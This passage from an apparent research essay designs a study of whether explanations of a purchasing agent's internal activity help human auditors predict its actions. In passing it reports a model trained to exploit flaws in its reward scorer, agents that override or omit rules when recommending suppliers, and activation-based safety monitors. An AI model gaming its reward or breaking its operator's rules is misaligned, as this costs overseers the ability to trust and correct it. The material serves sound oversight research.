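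Researchers could test the link between prediction and faithfulness more directly. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to create pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, then counts how often a measure of faithfulness scores that one higher. Applying the same test to simulation gain would show how often the more faithful explanation also improves predictions of the model's outputs more. Nofshin and colleagues' results suggest that it won't always do so, at least when faithfulness means accuracy close to a single input.

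### What researchers can conclude from a gain or a null result

A gain in a well-controlled study shows that the explanation made people better at predicting the model on inputs like those in the test. That may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the model. The gain is also some evidence of understanding, and the evidence is stronger if the test inputs differ from the ones people studied and include cases where a plausible but wrong account of the model would fail. But people with the same score may differ in whether they could notice that the model uses a forbidden feature or overrule a mistaken recommendation, so researchers have to test those abilities separately to make claims about them.

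If a null result is precise enough to rule out any worthwhile gain, it supports the practical conclusion that this explanation, presented in this way, doesn't help people like the participants predict the model. The participants may still have learned something. They may know a rule that few of the test items involved, have forgotten what they understood an hour earlier, or be able to change outputs that they can't predict. The explanation may also contain useful information, since a more skilled reader might have done better with it. Arora and colleagues' results don't support even the practical conclusion, because they don't rule out a gain of almost 9 points from the student's word weights.

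## A study that would show an explanation helps

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to handle purchase requests. The agent carries out most requests, refuses some, and occasionally makes an error, such as buying from a supplier that the company's rules exclude. The company's auditors try to predict what the agent will do with each request, so that a person can check the risky ones first. A study would need to test whether explanations of the agent's past actions improve the auditors' predictions.

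### Explanations translated from a model's internal activity

The explanations could come from a new kind of tool that translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

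*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model turns an activation, the list of numbers representing the model's state at one point in a text, into a few paragraphs. Another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the paragraphs alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. A text could meet that definition without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

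Apparently no one has published a test of whether people predict a model better after reading these explanations. The main evaluations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language models as readers. People graded 186 explanations and 22 audit reports, but only to check the automated graders. In the most relevant experiment, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the explanations, the auditor identified this root cause of the model's odd behaviours more often, but it didn't find significantly more of the behaviours themselves, which someone predicting outputs needs to know. The explanations also make many false claims about the text the model is processing, and are more reliable about the text's themes than its details.

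The closest human evidence comes from *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), in which 246 people rated a chatbot on six scales, such as honest to sycophantic, before and after a ten-minute chat. Some saw a chart of trait scores calculated from the model's activations, either fixed or updated after every message. Their ratings were closer to the scores than those of people without a chart, by 0.36 standard deviations. The updating chart also did better than the fixed one.

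The design accounts well for the effect of practice, because everyone completed a first session without a chart and the control group had no chart in the second session either. But the researchers marked people's ratings against the same kind of scores that the chart displayed. People with a chart could see it while making their first ratings, so they could do well by copying it. Karny and colleagues describe the first rating as mainly a comprehension check for the groups with a chart. They had confirmed that the scores track the level of a trait that a chatbot's instructions ask for, but they didn't show that people with a chart were better at anticipating what the chatbot would write. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) found that a similar chart increased people's trust in chatbots they were designing but didn't change how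 they revised them.

### The claim and the smallest gain worth having

The researchers should write down the claim before they collect any data:

*After 40 minutes with the explanations, professional auditors predict what this agent will do with purchase requests at least 5 percentage points more accurately than auditors who spend the same time with a plain summary of its past behaviour.*

Participants predict whether the agent will carry out the request correctly, refuse it, or make an error. A refusal counts as a refusal whether or not it was justified.

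The 5 points are based on the costs of the explanations and of wrong predictions. The figures below are invented, and a company would use its own.

- The explanations cost $1,000 per auditor per month. Running the tool costs $760, and the auditor spends four hours at $60 an hour keeping up with changes to the agent.
- Each auditor makes 500 predictions a month.
- Nine out of ten wrong predictions cause a delay or a needless check, which costs $10. The tenth lets an error through, which costs $310. The average cost is therefore (9 × $10 + $310) / 10 = $40.

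To pay for themselves, the explanations have to prevent 1,000/40 = 25 wrong predictions a month. With 500 predictions a month, that means raising accuracy by 5 percentage points.

This assumes that the explanations prevent cheap and expensive mistakes in the usual proportions. If they prevented only needless checks and delays, they would have to raise accuracy by 20 points to be worth their price, but if they prevented only missed errors, 0.6 points would be enough. The study therefore has to measure the cost of the auditors' decisions as well as their accuracy.

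### Four groups with the same reading time

The researchers randomly assign auditors to four groups. Everyone studies the same 40 past requests and what the agent did with each, for 40 minutes in total. The groups differ in what accompanies the requests:

| Group | Additional material | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | None | Shows what auditors learn from the agent's record |
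| Placebo | Text that rewords each request, in the same format and length as the explanations | Shows whether extra text makes people try harder |
| Summary | How often the agent carried out, refused or mishandled each kind of request | Shows what a company could achieve cheaply |
| Explanation | Text translated from the agent's internal activity | The material under test |

A placebo that rewords the request is less likely to mislead people than one that pairs real explanations with the wrong requests. Mismatched explanations might mislead them, as the placebo map in Colin and colleagues' study may have done.

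The summary might state that the agent refused 81% of requests above $5,000 that had no purchase order. It can draw on the company's whole log, because auditors would have that log without the tool. The main comparison is between the explanations and this summary, since the tool is worth $1,000 only if it helps auditors more than a table of counts would. The examples-only group is still necessary because the summary might mislead people, in which case the explanations could beat it without being useful.

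Simple information about a task can help people more than an explanation of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching documents, designed as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most people who saw highlighting from popular explanation methods thought it helped, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. A third group saw highlighting that was produced without using the model and marked passages the two documents had in common. This group did better than both of the others.

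Before the study phase, every auditor reads a short description of the agent and predicts how it will handle 20 requests. As in Karny and colleagues' experiment, the researchers use the auditors' scores on these predictions to adjust for differences in ability. The auditors work in a supervised room, so nobody can ask the agent for the answers. The test requests come without explanations, to avoid label leakage.

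### Which requests the auditors predict

Each auditor predicts 100 requests, which come from three pools:

- **Ordinary requests.** The researchers draw 240 at random from the company's recent log and give each auditor 60. The main result uses only these, so it reflects the agent's normal mixture of behaviour.
- **Rare failures.** If the agent errs on 2% of requests, an auditor's 60 ordinary requests will include only about one error. Another 80 requests therefore consist of 40 that often lead to errors and 40 similar ones that the agent handles correctly. Each auditor gets 20, mixed in with the rest. Without the similar requests, people could learn that anything unusual in the test means an error.
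- **Unfamiliar kinds.** The agent handles twelve kinds of request. Three of them, such as requests to change a supplier's bank details, appear in nobody's study materials, including the summary. Each auditor predicts 20 from a pool of 80.

The researchers report the three scores separately. Good scores on the unfamiliar kinds would suggest that auditors had learned something that applies beyond the cases they studied, though three kinds can't show how far.

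The researchers can sort the rare failures by what the agent says about the rule it broke, as *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) does. In that experiment, an agent recommended suppliers in workplace chat messages, sometimes in violation of a regulation. A language model then sorted the agent's stated reasons by whether they acknowledged the rule and overrode it, mentioned it in passing, left it out, or cited company policy instead. The new study should include many failures where the agent's reply never mentions the rule, because these are the hardest to notice from the reply alone.

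### When the agent's behaviour varies

Suppose the agent carries out a certain request on 70% of runs, refuses it on 20% and makes an error on 10%. An auditor who knows these rates will predict that the agent carries it out, and will be wrong 30% of the time when the prediction is checked against a single run.

The right target is therefore the set of three probabilities. To estimate them, the researchers run each request 100 times in a copy of the purchasing system, with the company's settings. If the model carries out a request in 70 of those runs, an auditor who predicts "carries out" earns 0.7 of a point instead of 1 or 0.

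This limits how accurate anyone can be. If the agent always does the same thing with 60% of requests and splits 70 to 30 on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is:

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%

If the highest achievable score is 88%, a group that scores 70% can improve by at most 18 points rather than 30, so a gain of 5 points is 28% of the possible improvement.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* ran each request 25 times. This left a 95% interval about 20 points wide for a single combination of conditions, so the paper based its claims about each model on results pooled across conditions. The interval is wider when an agent splits evenly between two outcomes, at roughly ±20 points with 25 runs, and 100 runs would narrow it to roughly ±10. Rare errors are also more likely to appear with more runs. An error that occurs 2% of the time has a 60% chance of never appearing in 25 runs, but only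 a 13% chance in 100.

Sampling error doesn't favour any group, because all four predict the same requests, but it does inflate the estimated ceiling. If the agent really splits evenly between two outcomes, the more frequent one will make up 58% of 25 runs on average, since chance always puts one of them ahead. The researchers can avoid this by using half of the runs to find the most common outcome and the other half to measure its share.

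Researchers also need a rule for how to count unclear runs. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* excluded runs in which the agent named no supplier, up to 12.7% of runs for one model, and so describes its compliance rates as upper bounds. In the purchasing study, a run that leaves the request undone counts as a refusal. Vaccaro recommends registering such rules in advance, along with the exact model version, settings, full prompts and access dates, because providers may change a model without changing its name.

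### Paying for honest probabilities

Auditors state a probability for each of the three outcomes, and the outcome they consider most likely counts as their prediction. The probabilities also show whether explanations make auditors overconfident, if the auditors have a reason to state their true beliefs.

A proper scoring rule provides that reason, because it gives people their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, is one example. An auditor who believes that an outcome has probability p but states q should expect:

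expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The auditor can't change the first term of the second line. The second term is zero only when q = p, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected penalty.

With three outcomes, the penalties add up to a number between 0 and 2. The bonus for a request could be $1 minus half of that total, calculated from one run drawn at random. For the request that the agent carries out 70% of the time, a participant who states 70%, 20% and 10% earns 77 cents on average, while one who states 100% for carrying it out earns 70 cents on average.

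Other payment schemes that sound fair can reward exaggeration. If auditors earned a dollar times the probability they gave to what happened, they would average 54 cents by reporting their true beliefs and 70 cents by claiming false certainty. A prize for the highest scorer can also reward exaggeration, because people who are behind gain by taking risks.

The Brier score has weaknesses too. Being slightly wrong barely lowers the bonus, so people have little reason to distinguish 70% from 75%. Cautious people may also avoid extreme probabilities to make their pay more predictable. Basing the bonus on 20 randomly chosen requests instead of one would reduce that temptation and cost about $15 per auditor.

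### A delayed test and a real decision

Two weeks later, each auditor predicts how the agent will respond to another 40 ordinary requests, taken from the sets that other auditors had in the first test. Nobody sees the study materials again. The researchers also rerun some of the original requests to check whether the agent has changed. If it has, a fall in accuracy may not be due to forgetting.

The auditors then receive 40 requests that the agent hasn't yet processed and choose which ones a colleague should check first. The company carries out the choices of one auditor, picked at random, so every auditor has reason to take the decision seriously. The researchers score each auditor by charging $10 for each check and $310 for each error that gets through. They use the error rate from the repeated runs, so leaving a request unchecked when it has a 5% chance of error costs $15.50. The explanations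 pay for themselves if they lower the average cost by at least $2 per request, which is the monthly $1,000 divided by 500 requests.

At these prices, a request is worth checking if its chance of error is above 10/310, or about 3%. An auditor can therefore be right that the agent will most likely carry out a request correctly and still be wrong to leave it unchecked. An explanation that helps auditors distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk could save the company money even if it doesn't change their predictions about whether the agent will carry out each request correctly.

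Chen and Talwalkar describe a collaboration with the fraud-detection company Feedzai that is a good precedent for testing decisions with the intended users. Professional fraud analysts reviewed real past transactions whose outcomes were known. Some saw only a model's score, while others also saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, which divides a prediction from decision trees among the input features. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions. Chen and Talwalkar conclude that existing methods are not useful for decision-making, which is broader than these results support. Their summary also gives no margins of error, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

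### What each result would mean

With the values assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation, 74 auditors per group are enough to detect a 5-point gain on the ordinary requests. The 95% interval would then be about ±3.5 points, so the researchers can state in advance how they will read the difference between the explanation and summary groups:

| Estimated gain | What the interval shows | Conclusion |
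|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 points | A gain of 5 points is ruled out | Against the claim |
| 1.5 to 3.5 points | Both zero and 5 points remain possible | Neither way |
| 3.5 to 8.5 points | There is a gain, but it may be under 5 points | The explanations help but may not be worth their cost |
| Above 8.5 points | The gain is more than 5 points | For the claim |

The standard in the last row is hard to meet. If the true gain is exactly 5 points, the study will probably find that the explanations help, but it will almost never show that their benefit outweighs their drawbacks. The decision test may settle whether it does, because it measures the drawbacks directly.

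The other comparisons can change the conclusion:

- If the explanation group does better than the summary group but no better than the examples-only group, the summary was probably misleading people, and the result doesn't support the claim.
- If the explanation and summary groups both clearly do better than the examples-only group and score about the same as each other, the explanations convey something true about the agent, but a free table conveys it as well.
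- If the placebo group does as well as the explanation group, the content of the explanations probably isn't what helped.
- If the gain appears only on familiar kinds of request, auditors can use the explanations for routine work but shouldn't rely on them when the agent gets a new task.
- If the gain disappears after two weeks, the company would have to budget for more study time, which raises the smallest gain worth having.
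- If predictions improve but decisions become more expensive, the explanations have failed at the job the company wanted them for, however good the accuracy figures look.

A ceiling or floor effect would count neither way, and a pilot should reveal one before the main study begins.

### Cost and scarce auditors

The study would have 296 auditors in four groups of 74. Each would spend three hours on it and receive $60 an hour plus a $15 bonus, which comes to $195 per auditor, or $57,720 altogether. Running 460 requests 100 times each, at 10 cents a run, would add $4,600. By comparison, the explanations would cost a company with 50 auditors $50,000 a month.

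Studies with laypeople are far cheaper. In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) published free software for testing explanations on people and ran their own experiment on a budget of $2,000. They recruited 371 laypeople at $9.92 an hour, and each person made 20 decisions with or without help from a model. The researchers measured how good the decisions were and asked people whether they could predict how the model would behave. The average answers were between 2.65 and 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers didn't test whether people could make these predictions.

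Ma and colleagues used their results to estimate how many participants a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between its six groups. They estimated 154 for decisions about credit risk and 22,395 for predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend. Much of this gap seems to arise because the groups' accuracy differed by up to 26 points on the first task but only 5 on the second. Some of the differences on the second task may have been due to chance. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to noisier results on the second task, but the standard errors they report for accuracy are about 2 points on both. Basing the sample size on the smallest gain worth having, instead of on the observed differences, avoids recruiting thousands of people to look for a difference too small to matter.

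Money may be easier to find than auditors. The fraud analysts at Feedzai had to take time away from their normal work, which Chen and Talwalkar list among the experiment's many logistical difficulties. They recommend narrowing the options with cheaper tests first, and the purchasing study could do this in three stages:

1. Language models or small trained models act as the auditors in a pilot, which identifies unsuitable test requests and explanations that seem to contain nothing useful.
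2. Accounting students go through the full study with all four groups. This is the cheapest way to find out whether a placebo works as well as the explanations.
3. Professional auditors take part in only the summary and explanation groups, which halves the number needed to 148.

The baseline test can reduce the number further. If it accounts for half of the variance between auditors, 51 per group are enough, or 102 altogether. Few companies employ that many, so several that use the same agent would have to take part together. The students can't fully replace the professionals in the two missing groups. If auditors do better with the explanations than with the summary, the summary may have misled them, or any extra text might have worked as well. The evidence against both possibilities would come from the students, who have less experience.
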